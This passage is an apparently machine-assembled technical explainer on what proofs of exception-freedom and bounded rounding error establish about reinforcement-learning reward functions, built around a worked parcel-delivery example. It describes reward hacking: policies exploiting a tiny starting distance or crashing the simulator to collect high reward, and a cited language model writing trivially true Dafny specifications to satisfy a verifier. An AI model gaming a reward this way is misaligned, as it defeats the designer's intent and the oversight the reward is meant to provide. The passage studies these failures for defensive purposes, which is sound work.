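# What proofs of exception-freedom and bounded rounding error do and do not guarantee about a reward function

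## What is being proved, and about which reward function?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, by giving it a number after each step and adjusting its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the program that computes this number. It can divide by zero, overflow, or lose accuracy through rounding. Engineers can use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to prove that a reward function never divides by zero or overflows, that its result stays within a stated distance of the exact mathematical result, and that every reward lies in a stated interval. These proofs concern only the code and the formula it implements. They do not cover the gap between that formula and what the designer wanted, which an agent exploits when it earns high reward without doing its task.

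### Agents, policies and returns

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state (possibly at random), and the reward function returns a number for that transition. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines it as a mapping from states to actions; in more general definitions, the policy assigns a probability to each action.

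Training looks for a policy with a large total reward over a whole run, so it needs a convention for weighing early rewards against late ones. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the standard convention, in which the reward at step t carries the weight γ^t:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is always below 1 here. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. The return of a policy, J(π), is the expected value of G when the agent follows π.

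The theoretical reward function takes real values, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires that its absolute value never exceed some constant R_max. A program does not automatically meet either condition. It returns machine numbers, which only approximate real numbers, and writing it does not by itself guarantee a bound on their size.

### The delivery example

One small reward function serves as the worked case throughout. A robot pushes a parcel across a floor to a door. Let d be the parcel's distance from the door after the current step, d_prev its distance before that step, and d0 its distance at the start of the episode (one run from start to finish). Distances lie between 0 and 10 m, and the parcel moves at most 0.5 m in a step. The robot earns the progress it made in the step, as a fraction of the starting distance, plus a bonus of 1 when the parcel comes within 5 cm of the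 door, which ends the episode:

R(d_prev, d, d0) = max(0, d_prev − d) / d0 + b(d), where b(d) = 1 if d ≤ 0.05 and b(d) = 0 otherwise.

In code:

```python
def reward(d_prev, d, d0):
    r = max(0.0, d_prev - d) / d0
    if d <= 0.05:
        r = r + 1.0    # the episode ends here
    return r
```

The discount factor is 0.99. If the reward were only the bonus, without the progress term, an untrained robot that pushes at random might never reach the door and so would have nothing to learn from. Rewarding progress toward the goal, which practitioners call reward shaping, makes the task easier to learn. Dividing by d0 puts near and far starting points on the same scale.

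Suppose the parcel starts 10 m from the door. A robot that pushes it straight there at full speed needs 20 steps. It earns 0.05 on each of the first 19 steps and 1.05 on the last, for a total of 2, or a discounted return of about 1.737. At half speed, the robot needs 40 steps and the discounted return falls to about 1.503. A robot that stands still gets 0. For these three behaviours, at least, the formula ranks prompt delivery above slow delivery and slow delivery above none, as a designer would want.

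### Floating-point numbers

Nearly all numerical code, including reward functions, uses floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent and a fraction with a fixed number of binary digits. Double precision, the common 64-bit format, keeps 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. Only finitely many numbers fit the format, so the machine has to round the result of almost every operation to a neighbouring number that fits. In double precision with rounding to nearest, the relative error of a single operation is at most the unit roundoff, u = 2^-53, or about 1.1 × 10^-16, as long as the result is neither too large nor too close to zero for the format.

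Errors of that size are usually negligible, but they do not always stay small. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the project page of an analyser for C programs, gives a short program that starts from x = 1,125,899,973,951,488, computes x + 1 and x − 1, stores both results in the shorter 32-bit format and prints their difference. The difference should be 2, but the program prints 134,217,728. Adjacent numbers of this size in the 32-bit format are exactly that far apart, and x is halfway between two of them, so x + 1 rounds up to one and x − 1 rounds down to the other.

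The format also has a largest finite value, which *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* (Miné, 2004) gives as (2 − 2^-p) · 2^(2^e − bias − 2), where p is the number of stored fraction digits, e the number of exponent digits and bias a constant of the format. For double precision (p = 52, e = 11, bias = 1023), this is about 1.8 × 10^308. A result beyond it overflows to a special value, infinity, and an undefined operation such as 0/0 produces another, NaN ("not a number").

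Rounding affects the delivery reward from the first step. When the parcel moves from 10 m to 9.5 m, the exact reward is 0.5/10, or 0.05. No finite binary fraction equals 0.05, so the code returns 0.05000000000000000277… instead. The difference, about 2.8 × 10^-18, has no practical effect here, but it means that the code and the formula define different functions.

### Three reward functions under one name

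"The reward function" of a system may mean any of three things. The implemented reward, R_fl, is what the code computes in floating-point arithmetic. The real-valued specification, R_real, is the same formula evaluated in exact real arithmetic. The intended reward, R_int, would rank behaviours as the designer wants, and usually nobody has written it down. In the delivery example, R_fl is the Python function, R_real is the formula above it, and R_int is whatever reward would correctly score a robot for getting parcels to the door.

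Two separate literatures distinguish R_fl, R_real and R_int. Rounding error analysis separates R_fl from R_real. Writing about numerical programs in general, Kellison (2025), in *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis*, describes an algorithm on the real numbers and its floating-point implementation as closely related but not equivalent programs, and treats rounding error analysis as a measurement of the distance between them. Work on AI safety separates R_real from R_int. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes the task a designer wants done from the proxy objective the designer specifies, and both from what the system actually does. A proxy objective in this sense is normally a formula, and the question of how faithfully a machine evaluates it does not arise.

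Each proof holds for a stated set X of inputs. The ranges of these inputs and the relations between them are the proof's input assumptions. For the delivery reward, these would include that distances lie between 0 and 10 and that d differs from d_prev by at most 0.5, along with any constraints on d0.

| Proof | What it states for every input x in X | Reward functions involved |
|---|---|---|
| Exception-freedom | no operation in the computation of R_fl(x) overflows, divides by zero or is otherwise invalid | R_fl |
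| Range bound | R_fl(x) lies between a and b | R_fl |
| Roundoff bound | R_fl(x) and R_real(x) differ by at most ε | R_fl and R_real |

Miné treats proving exception-freedom and bounding rounding error as separate tasks. He writes that much research characterises the difference between a computation on real numbers and its floating-point counterpart, whereas his own seeks to prove only that exceptional behaviour never occurs. He considers this the simpler problem, and one that scales to programs of hundreds of thousands of lines. Range bounds and roundoff bounds, however, usually come from the same run of a tool. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) describes the usual order, in which the analysis first bounds the range of every intermediate expression and then computes how large the rounding errors can be. The ranges must come first because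 the size of an absolute rounding error depends on the size of the number. Neighbouring double-precision numbers just below 10 are about 1.8 × 10^-15 apart, while those around 0.05 are 256 times closer together.

R_int does not appear in the table, and better tools would not change that. A static analyser checks a program against a mathematical statement that somebody has to supply. If the designer could state R_int mathematically, it would be sensible to implement it and train on it directly. But the designer would still face the original question of whether the written version is what they want.

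A reward function whose whole body is `return 0.0` passes all of the proofs. It raises no exception on any input, its rounding error is exactly zero, and its range is the single value 0. But it gives every policy the same return, so training a robot on it does not favor policies that touch the parcel over policies that don't.

A constant reward is merely useless, but one that rewards the wrong thing is more troublesome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without bringing about the intended outcome, and attributes it to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions "hackable" when some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. In the LessWrong discussion of *Specification gaming*, a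 reply from the authors' side treats capturing the task as a design problem, separate from implementation problems such as an agent tampering with its own reward. By that division, rounding error is also an implementation problem, and removing it does not change the design.

A model can exploit a reward even when the reward is itself a formal check. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a language model that learned to write specifications for programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The model earned reward when the verifier confirmed that a specification was consistent with the code, and it began writing weak specifications that were trivially true of the code. The verifier was correct to accept them, so the researchers added a term to the reward meant to favour stronger specifications.

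### Sound analysis

There are about 4.6 × 10^18 double-precision numbers between 0 and 10, and the delivery reward takes three inputs, so testing every combination is infeasible. According to the Astrée page, whether a program can ever produce a run-time error is also undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program. Sound analysers instead compute a set that contains every value the program can produce and may also contain others. If that set contains no errors, no execution of the program can produce one.

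The simplest version of the idea is interval arithmetic, which replaces each variable by a lower and an upper bound. To subtract [b⁻, b⁺] from [a⁻, a⁺], the analyser takes a⁻ − b⁺ as the new lower bound and a⁺ − b⁻ as the new upper bound. It rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, so that its own rounding errors cannot push a possible value outside. In the delivery reward both d_prev and d lie in [0, 10]. Hence

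d_prev − d lies in [0 − 10, 10 − 0] = [−10, 10], and max(0, d_prev − d) lies in [0, 10].

The true range of the second expression is [0, 0.5], since the parcel moves at most half a metre in a step. The computed interval, [−10, 10], is correct because it contains the true range, but its upper bound is twenty times too large. Interval arithmetic treats the two distances as unrelated, so it allows for a parcel that jumps from 10 m to the door in one step. The interval is still narrow enough to prove that the subtraction never overflows. But an engineer who wanted to prove that the progress in one step never exceeds 0.5 would get a false alarm, and would have to give the analyser the missing relation between the two distances.

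Loops can make the analysis's overestimate grow. Miné's example is a rate limiter, a routine that follows an input signal between −128 and 128 while changing its output by at most 16 per cycle. The output always stays within [−128, 128], but plain interval analysis widens its estimate by 16 in each direction on every cycle, and if the loop runs long enough, it falsely reports a possible overflow. His remedy is a family of analyses that also track relations between variables.

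Mauborgne (2004) explains in *Astrée* that if a sound analyser raises no alarm, no error of the kinds it checks for can occur on any input. An alarm, however, may point to a real error or only to a loose bound. Cousot (2007) therefore calls the approach sound but incomplete, and notes that people generally have to sort out the false alarms by reading the code, at great cost. According to the Astrée page, general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10 to 20% of a program's basic operations. The page also reports that in November 2003 Astrée, which its developers had closely tailored to control software, raised none on the primary flight control program of the Airbus A340. The analysis covered about 132,000 lines of C and took an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC.

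Tools that bound rounding error have not reached that scale. According to Kellison, they tend to overestimate the error, struggle beyond a few hundred floating-point operations, and mostly handle only code without loops or conditional branches. The delivery reward is far below that size, with one subtraction, one division and one addition, but it contains a branch.

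## What does a proof that no overflow, NaN or division by zero occurs establish?

Exception-freedom is proved first because the other two proofs depend on it. An infinite reward has no finite range, and the distance between NaN and an exact result is undefined. Work on accuracy often assumes that nothing overflows. For example, *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (Demmel, Henry and colleagues, 2026) grades matrix-multiplication routines by their rounding error on that assumption and leaves exceptions to future work.

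### The property, stated exactly

Nearly all processors follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Under this standard, when an exception occurs during a calculation, the operation returns a default result and the program continues, unless the programmer specifies otherwise. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* (Monniaux, 2008) lists the five exceptions and their defaults. The last column gives an example of each from the delivery reward.

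| Exception | When it occurs | Default result | In the delivery reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid operation | the result has no meaning, as with 0/0 or ∞ − ∞ | NaN | no progress, d0 = 0 |
| Division by zero | a nonzero number is divided by zero | +∞ or −∞ | 0.5 m of progress, d0 = 0 |
| Overflow | the result is too large for the format | +∞ or −∞ | 0.5 m of progress, d0 = 10^-309 |
| Underflow | the result is too close to zero for full accuracy | a tiny number or zero | 3 × 10^-308 m of progress, d0 = 10 |
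| Inexact | the result does not fit the format | the rounded result | 0.5 m of progress, d0 = 10 |

A proof of exception-freedom covers invalid operations, division by zero and overflow. It leaves out inexact results because almost every division is inexact. It also leaves out underflow, which Monniaux considers generally harmless, although it complicates bounds on rounding error.

The proof needs a separate clause for integer overflow, because integer overflow raises no floating-point exception. When an integer result does not fit its type, many machines keep only the low-order digits, so a large positive number can become negative. In *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless*, Gilot, Bergström and Darulova (2026) report this fault in code from the chess site Lichess that scores a player's accuracy as 100 × (moves − errors) / moves. The score should lie between 0 and 100, but their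 verifier, Stainless, found an input with about 1.07 billion moves for which the integer product wraps around to −31,768 and the score is slightly negative. Dividing before multiplying by 100 removes the fault.

Wrap-around could do more damage in the delivery reward. Suppose the simulator stored distances as unsigned 16-bit counts of millimetres. If a robot pushed the parcel from 9.5 m to 10 m away from the door, the code would compute 9,500 − 10,000, which wraps around to 65,036. The code would count this as 65 m of progress and give a reward of about 6.5 for a push in the wrong direction. Whether an analyser reports such cases can depend on its settings. According to *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, by Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, Astrée counts wrap-around as an error where the user's programming guidelines forbid it, even if the result is well defined on the machine.

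The full property is therefore that, for every input x in X, no floating-point operation in the computation of R_fl(x) is invalid, divides by zero or overflows, and no integer operation leaves the range of its type.

If all the inputs are finite, it follows that the reward is finite too. Suppose that an infinity or a NaN did appear somewhere in the computation. The first one would have to come from an operation on finite numbers, and such an operation produces an infinity or a NaN only by raising one of the three exceptions that the proof rules out. (The argument also requires that the programmer has not written an infinity or a NaN into the code as a constant.)

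A program can raise floating-point exceptions and still return the right answer. *Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK* (Demmel, Dongarra and colleagues, 2022) describes an eigenvalue routine whose inner loop can overflow and produce NaN on rare inputs. The routine checks for NaN only once every 128 iterations, because checking each time would slow down the common case. An analyser that forbids all exceptions would reject this routine, although it works as intended.

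### How the delivery reward fails

The delivery formula divides by d0, so R_real has no value at d0 = 0. R_fl has a value there because the standard prescribes a default result. Suppose an episode starts with the parcel exactly at the door. If the robot first pushes it half a metre away, the progress term is max(0, −0.5)/0, which is 0/0, so the reward is NaN. If the robot then pushes it back, the progress term is 0.5/0, so the reward is infinite.

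Whether the user sees an error or a warning depends on the type of the numbers. Plain Python stops with an error at both divisions. NumPy, the library that most Python simulators use for numerical work, prints a warning by default and continues with NaN or infinity. C normally continues without a message.

*Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a page in the documentation of the widely used reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3, warns that NaNs and infinities can spread through training until the whole model is corrupted. A sum with one NaN term is NaN, so a single NaN reward makes the episode's return NaN. An update computed from this return is also NaN, and adding it to the policy's parameters makes them NaN. An infinite reward can also produce NaN, because many training methods subtract an average return from each individual return, and ∞ − ∞ is NaN.

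Assuming d0 > 0 is not enough to prevent this. If d0 is positive but below about 2.8 × 10^-309, then 0.5/d0 exceeds the largest double-precision number and overflows to infinity. Plain Python raises an error for division by zero but returns infinity here without one. Some processors also replace numbers this small with zero to save time, and Demmel and colleagues note that this setting can determine whether a division signals division by zero.

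Assuming d0 ≥ 1 removes all of these cases, because the divisor cannot be zero and dividing by a number of at least 1 cannot make the progress term larger. The assumption is much stronger than the proof requires. With distances of at most 10 m, any lower bound on d0 above about 5.6 × 10^-308 would rule out overflow. But exception-freedom puts no useful limit on the size of the reward. Under such a small bound, a half-metre push from a starting distance of 10^-300 m would produce a reward of 5 × 10^299 without raising an exception.

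### How an analyser proves it

An analyser applies interval arithmetic to each operation in turn and checks whether the intervals allow it to fail. For the delivery reward with d_prev and d in [0, 10] and d0 in [1, 10], the steps are:

| Expression | Computed interval | Why no exception can occur |
|---|---|---|
| d_prev − d | [−10, 10] | both inputs are finite and the result is far below the overflow limit |
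| max(0, d_prev − d) | [0, 10] | the operation only selects one of its arguments |
| max(0, d_prev − d) / d0 | [0, 10] | the divisor's interval, [1, 10], excludes zero |
| adding 1 when d ≤ 0.05 | [1, 11] | the result is far below the overflow limit |

The proof depends on the lower limit on d0, but not on the 0.5 m limit on how far the parcel moves in a step. If the engineer instead gives d0 the interval [0, 10], the divisor's interval contains zero, and the analyser raises an alarm for a division by zero that can actually occur.

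Astrée does the same on a much larger scale. Souyris and Delmas's *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* describes how Airbus engineers use it. Astrée raises an alarm at an operation if any memory state it has not ruled out there would cause the operation to fail. Cousot and colleagues report that it raised no false alarms on the A340's flight-control software or on a 400,000-line program, which took just under twelve hours to analyse.

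Reaching zero alarms usually takes some work. Souyris and Delmas started with 467 alarms on a control program of about 200,000 lines, and reduced them to 327 by adjusting the analyser's options. Many of these came from a function that interpolates between neighbouring entries of a table and divides by the difference between them. Neighbouring entries in the table they examined always differ by more than 1, so the divisor could not be zero. But Astrée had analysed all positions in the table together, without keeping track of which entries were neighbours. When the engineers set it to analyse each position separately, only 11 alarms remained. One of those was genuine, because the code converted a constant in a way that the C standard leaves up to the compiler. By the end of the work, no false alarms remained.

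An engineer cannot safely ignore an alarm that looks unimportant, because after raising it Astrée checks the rest of the program only for runs in which that error did not occur. Souyris and Delmas give the example of two consecutive lines that both compute 1/X, where X may be zero. Astrée reports only the first, since the program reaches the second line only if X was not zero. In the delivery reward with d0 in [0, 10], the lack of an alarm at the addition would likewise mean little until someone had dealt with the alarm at the division.

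The proof also depends on assumptions about the order of operations, the compiler and the number format. Demmel and colleagues give the example of adding x, x, −x and −x, where x is finite but x + x overflows. Depending on the order of the additions, the result is +∞, −∞, NaN or 0, and parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Monniaux warns that some compilers rearrange calculations or assume that NaN never occurs, so a proof about the source code may not hold for the compiled program. The proof also doesn't cover converting the reward to a smaller number format after the function returns. That conversion can overflow, since the largest finite value in half precision, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, is 65,504.

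### A NaN that comes in from outside

The argument that a finite input gives a finite reward fails if an input is already NaN. A quiet NaN, the ordinary kind, passes through arithmetic without raising an exception. Demmel and colleagues point out that 3 + NaN returns NaN and 3 + ∞ returns ∞, both without an exception. The exception flags, which record whether an exception has occurred, therefore can't be used to detect that a program received a quiet NaN as input. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation gives a similar example, in which NumPy is set to raise an error on every floating-point exception but still adds 1 to a NaN without raising one.

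Every comparison with NaN is false, even NaN = NaN, except "not equal", which is true. The standard requires an ordering comparison such as d ≤ 0.05 to raise the invalid-operation flag when d is NaN, but Python ignores the flag and evaluates the comparison as false.

Python's `max` compares its arguments, so when one of them is NaN, the result depends on their order. `max(0.0, nan)` returns 0.0, while `max(nan, 0.0)` returns NaN. The delivery code uses the first order. If a fault in the simulator makes d NaN, then d_prev − d is NaN, `max` returns 0.0, the test for the bonus is false, and the reward is 0. A robot that stands still gets the same reward, so the record of rewards doesn't reveal the fault. Reversing the arguments would give the same result for all real numbers, but here it would make the reward NaN and expose the fault.

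The standard itself caused some of the confusion. According to Demmel and colleagues, the 2008 version's minimum and maximum operations might or might not pass on a NaN, and their result could depend on how a program grouped them. The 2019 version added operations that return NaN if either argument is NaN. According to a contributor to *RFC*, a discussion on the LLVM compiler project's forum, the new operations are only recommended, and they include a second pair that ignores a NaN unless every argument is one. Code that calls "max" may therefore return a NaN or ignore it, depending on the language and compiler. Python's built-in `max` simply compares its arguments.

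A NaN can also disappear inside a library. Demmel and colleagues studied BLAS and LAPACK, the standard libraries for linear algebra. The BLAS routine that finds the largest entry of a list returns position 3 for [0, NaN, 2] but position 1 for [NaN, 0, 2]. They also trace what happens when an older version of a LAPACK routine solves these two equations:

1·x₁ + 0·x₂ = 0
NaN·x₁ + 2·x₂ = 1

The routine finds x₁ = 0 and then must subtract NaN · 0 from the second equation. Under the standard, this product is NaN, so x₂ should also be NaN. But the routine skips multiplications by zero to save time, and it returns x₂ = 0.5. If a reward function used such a routine to estimate the parcel's position from several sensors, it could return an ordinary-looking reward computed from a broken reading.

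Stainless addresses the problem by requiring a proof, at every comparison, that neither side is NaN. Gilot and colleagues tried this on 103 functions from open-source projects. Nine contained floating-point comparisons, and none of the nine handled NaN properly. Two returned a valid-looking result for a NaN input. Stainless reported all of these cases.

Excluding NaN and infinity from the inputs is not always enough either. Gilot and colleagues also examined a function from Apache Spark, a data-processing system, that multiplies 2 by a label and then by a prediction. If the label is finite but huge, the first product overflows to infinity, and multiplying that by a prediction of 0 gives NaN. Proving that the function never returns NaN requires limiting the size of the inputs or changing the order of multiplication.

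### Input assumptions when an optimiser chooses the states

The result for the delivery reward is that no exception occurs if d_prev and d lie in [0, 10] and d0 lies in [1, 10]. Astrée's results are also conditional. Cousot and colleagues explain that users can supply a trusted configuration file with limits on sensor values, and that Astrée treats floating-point inputs from the environment as never being NaN. The file can also limit how long the program runs. In one of their examples, accumulated rounding error can make a variable drift slowly upwards, and Astrée bounds the variable at about 30.7 if the program runs for at most 3.6 million clock ticks. A reward function that keeps a running total would need a similar limit on episode length.

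In an aircraft, the physics of the sensors gives engineers some reason to trust the assumed input ranges. A reward function's inputs, however, depend on which states the policy reaches, and training changes the policy to favour states with high reward. Ranges taken from typical runs of earlier policies may therefore not hold for the policy that training eventually produces.

This can happen with the delivery reward. Suppose that each episode starts with the parcel where the last one left it, and that an engineer assumes d0 ≥ 1 based on logs from early training, when the robot never reached the door. After the robot's first success, the next episode might start at 0.03 m. If the robot then pushes the parcel half a metre away and half a metre back, it earns 0.5/0.03, or about 16.7, for the second push, plus the bonus of 1. It would earn only 2 in total for delivering a parcel from 10 m away.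 Because the reward grows as d0 shrinks, training favours policies that leave the parcel as close to the door as possible. If the simulator sets the distance to exactly zero when the parcel touches the door, the next episode starts at d0 = 0, where the reward can be infinite.

Security researchers face a similar problem, with an attacker in place of the optimiser. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had language models write small test programs so that a sound analyser could check warnings about Android device drivers. In one driver, one input normally lies between 0 and 16. A model could reasonably write this range into the test program, and the analyser would then correctly prove that no error occurs within it. But the driver also accepts negative values, and one of them becomes 17 when shortened to 32 bits, which lets the driver write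 past the end of an array. Their system, EVIDENT, therefore makes such inputs cover the full range of their type. It missed none of 40 confirmed bugs, while GPT-5.5 missed between 11 and 18 when it made the final decision itself.

The same policy would suit a reward function. The engineer would start with every value the simulator can produce and narrow the range only where something enforces the narrower one.

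The code that resets the environment can enforce d0 ≥ 1 by drawing a new starting position whenever the parcel is less than a metre from the door. This works because d0 stays the same for the whole episode. The check does not constrain d and d_prev, which change at every step.

A runtime check at the top of the reward function can cover all three inputs if the programmer writes it to handle NaN. The test `if d0 < 1: stop` lets a NaN through because NaN < 1 is false, whereas `if not (d0 >= 1): stop` catches it. Gilot and colleagues found comments in real code where the programmer had assumed that an input was valid because a comparison was false. Stable-Baselines3 has a check that monitors actions, observations and rewards for NaN and infinity. It would miss a NaN that `max` has already turned into 0, unless the same NaN also appeared in the robot's observations. It also does not check that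 values lie in the range a proof assumes.

The most thorough option is to prove that the simulator keeps its outputs within the assumed ranges whatever the policy does. The reward function would not then need to check them. But the proof would require analysing the whole simulator, and Astrée, for example, excludes programs that allocate memory while running or call C libraries, as many simulators do.

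### Repairs that change the formula

When an analyser reports a possible NaN, the quickest fix is often to change the code until the alarm goes away. The new code may be proved free of such errors and still reward the wrong behaviour.

Suppose that the designer wants faster deliveries and makes every step cost 1. The simulator occasionally fails and reports NaN for the parcel's position, so the designer also has the function return 0 in that case:

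```python
def reward(d_prev, d, d0):
    if isnan(d_prev) or isnan(d) or isnan(d0):
        return 0.0
    r = max(0.0, d_prev - d) / d0 - 1.0
    if d <= 0.05:
        r = r + 1.0    # the episode ends here
    return r
```

This function is exception-free even if some inputs are NaN, as long as the others stay in their ranges. Prompt delivery from 10 m now has a discounted return of about −16.5, delivery at half speed about −31.6, and standing still forever −100. But if the robot can make the simulator fail on the first step, for instance by ramming the parcel into a corner, and the simulator stays broken, every reward is 0 and the return is 0, which is now the best available.

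The same repair would do little harm in the original delivery reward, which has no step cost. The lowest possible reward there is 0, so the robot would gain no more by breaking the simulation than by standing still. The right replacement value depends on what else the robot can earn, which the proof does not cover. With the step cost, ending the episode with a reward of −100 would make breaking the simulation exactly as bad as standing still forever, and any lower value would make it worse.

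Programmers often handle division by zero in other ways, such as adding a small constant to the divisor or using NumPy's `nan_to_num` to replace NaN with 0 and infinity with the largest finite number. The table compares several fixes to the progress term. The middle columns give the term's value for a normal half-metre push from 10 m and for a half-metre push back to the door when d0 = 0.

| Progress term | Normal push, d0 = 10 | Push back, d0 = 0 | Exception-free for all d0 in [0, 10]? |
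|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.05 | ∞ | no |
| return 0 if d0 = 0 | 0.05 | 0 | no, a tiny d0 still overflows |
| apply `nan_to_num` to the result | 0.05 | 1.8 × 10^308 | no, the division still fails first |
| divide by d0 + 10^-8 | 0.04999999995 | 50,000,000 | yes |
| divide by max(d0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.5 | yes |

Adding 10^-8 lets the code pass the analyser, but the reward for a single push can then be 25 million times the reward for a full delivery from 10 m. It also changes the normal reward by about 5 × 10^-11, about 18 million times the rounding error in the original code. A roundoff bound for the new code would not include this change, because the programmer has replaced R_real with a different formula and the bound would apply to the code's distance from that new formula.

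Dividing by max(d0, 1) leaves the reward unchanged where d0 ≥ 1 and keeps it small elsewhere. But a robot that starts 20 cm from the door now earns 0.2 for its progress instead of 1, and the designer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

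## What does a bound on rounding error establish?

If no exception can occur, R_fl and R_real differ by a finite amount on every input in X. The worst-case rounding error is the largest of these differences:

max over x in X of |R_fl(x) − R_real(x)|

Tools can rarely compute this maximum exactly, so they prove an upper limit on it, called the roundoff bound ε. X is usually a box, with one interval for each input. The intervals must be finite, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers.

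ε limits the absolute error, which has the same units as the reward. The relative error is the absolute error divided by |R_real(x)|. Izycheva and Darulova (2017), in *On Sound Relative Error Bounds for Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give the example of an absolute error of 0.1, which may be acceptable if the result is much larger than 0.1 but not if it is about 0.1. Relative error has its own difficulty, since it is undefined where the exact result is zero, as it is for a robot that stands still. Most tools divide the largest absolute error by the smallest size of the result, so they report no relative bound if the result can be zero anywhere in X. According to Izycheva and Darulova, this happens on most standard benchmarks. They bounded the ratio directly instead, which gave limits up to six orders of magnitude tighter. On some benchmarks they could also confine the failure to small parts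 of X by splitting it up.

### The error of one operation

Nearly all of these tools start from the same model of a single operation. If fl(a op b) is the machine's result for an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, then

fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + e) + δ, with |e| ≤ u and |δ| ≤ 2^-1075 in double precision.

The term e is the relative error of ordinary rounding, and δ is the absolute error from underflow. Very close to zero, the gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers stop shrinking, so the relative error can be large. The absolute error is still at most half the smallest positive floating-point number, or about 2.5 × 10^-324. Addition and subtraction don't need δ, because their results are exact this close to zero.

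The model does not hold if an operation overflows or is invalid, which is another reason to prove exception-freedom first. It also does not hold on processors that replace tiny numbers with zero, because the error from underflow can then be much larger than 2^-1075.

### The bound for the delivery reward

Suppose that d_prev and d lie in [0, 10] and differ by at most 0.5, that d0 lies in [1, 10], and that all three are double-precision numbers. Suppose also that R_fl and R_real agree on whether the parcel is within 5 cm of the door (the next section covers inputs where they disagree). The final step of an episode has the most operations because it adds the bonus.

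Let p = max(0, d_prev − d) be the progress and q = p/d0 the exact progress term, which is at most 0.5. The code computes:

1. the progress, p(1 + e₁), since the subtraction rounds and `max` does not;
2. the progress term, q(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂), leaving out δ;
3. the reward, (1 + q(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂))(1 + e₃).

The exact reward is 1 + q. Subtracting it and dropping products of two or more errors leaves

R_fl − R_real ≈ q·e₁ + q·e₂ + (1 + q)·e₃,

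which is at most (1 + 3q)u in size. With q ≤ 0.5, the bound is 2.5u, or about 2.8 × 10^-16. The dropped products add at most about 1.9 × 10^-32, and underflow adds far less.

The true maximum error is smaller still. The final sum lies between 1 and 1.5, where neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2u apart, so rounding to the nearest one causes an error of at most u, whereas the standard model allows 1.5u. By the same argument, the subtraction and the division contribute at most u/4 each, for a total of at most 1.5u. So even for three operations, the standard model's bound exceeds the true maximum by at least two-thirds.

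If the engineer leaves out the relation between d_prev and d, q can be as large as 10 and the bound becomes 31u, or about 3.4 × 10^-15. This is a correct bound for a larger set of inputs. The bound also depends on the lower limit on d0. If d0 could be as small as 1 cm, q could reach 50 and the bound would be 151u.

One of the repairs from the previous section, dividing by d0 + 10^-8, greatly increases the absolute error bound even though the relative error is small. With d0 in [0, 10], the absolute bound for the repaired code is about 2.8 × 10^-8, a hundred million times the original bound. But the reward can now reach 50 million, and the relative error at that point is only about 5u, so the code computes this large reward very accurately.

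The bound also depends on the number format and on whether the inputs are already in that format. If the code first has to round the distances to that format, the worst case is a push from 10 m to 9.5 m with d0 = 1. Rounding d_prev, d and d0 then contributes up to 10u, 9.5u and 0.5u, and the subtraction and the division add up to 0.5u each. The code skips the final addition because the parcel is too far from the door to earn the bonus. The total is 21u, compared with 2.5u for exact inputs.

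| Format | u | Bound with exact inputs (2.5u) | Bound with rounded inputs (21u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| double, 64-bit | 1.1 × 10^-16 | 2.8 × 10^-16 | 2.3 × 10^-15 |
| single, 32-bit | 6.0 × 10^-8 | 1.5 × 10^-7 | 1.3 × 10^-6 |
| half, 16-bit | 4.9 × 10^-4 | 0.0012 | 0.010 |

Between 8 and 10 m, adjacent half-precision distances are about 7.8 mm apart, so a 3 mm push may count as either no progress or 7.8 mm of progress.

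### Propagating ranges and errors

Darulova and Volkova (2018), in *Sound Approximation of Programs with Elementary Functions*, describe how the tool Daisy finds such bounds automatically. Once it has the ranges of all intermediate results, it works through the operations again, carrying forward the error so far and adding the new rounding error, which is at most u times the largest value in the range. Applied by hand to the final step of the delivery reward, without the relation between the two distances, this method gives:

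| Operation | Range of result | Inherited error | New rounding error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d_prev − d | [−10, 10] | 0 | 10u | 10u |
| max(0, …) | [0, 10] | 10u | 0 | 10u |
| … / d0 | [0, 10] | 10u | 10u | 20u |
| … + 1 | [1, 11] | 20u | 11u | 31u |

The inherited error does not grow at `max` or at the division, because `max` cannot move two numbers further apart and d0 is at least 1.

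The range and the error need separate columns. Izycheva and Darulova consider running the whole program in interval arithmetic and taking the width of the final interval as the error bound. This would be sound but far too pessimistic, because most of the width comes from the spread of the inputs. Here the final interval is 10 wide, while the error is at most 31u.

Affine arithmetic reduces the overestimate that interval arithmetic produces by treating related quantities as unrelated. It writes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. For example, d_prev could be 5 + 5s₁, and d could be 5 + 5s₁ + 0.5s₂, which records that the parcel moves at most half a metre. Their difference is −0.5s₂, so its range is [−0.5, 0.5]. Affine arithmetic works less well when the program is not linear. *An Abstraction-guided Approach to Scalable and Rigorous Floating-Point Error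 Analysis* (Das, Briggs and colleagues, 2020) gives x/(x + 1) as a small expression for which its bounds can be too wide. Other tools produce tighter bounds but take longer. Fluctuat splits the ranges of up to two inputs and analyses each piece separately, while Rosa, Daisy's predecessor, uses an automatic solver to narrow the ranges.

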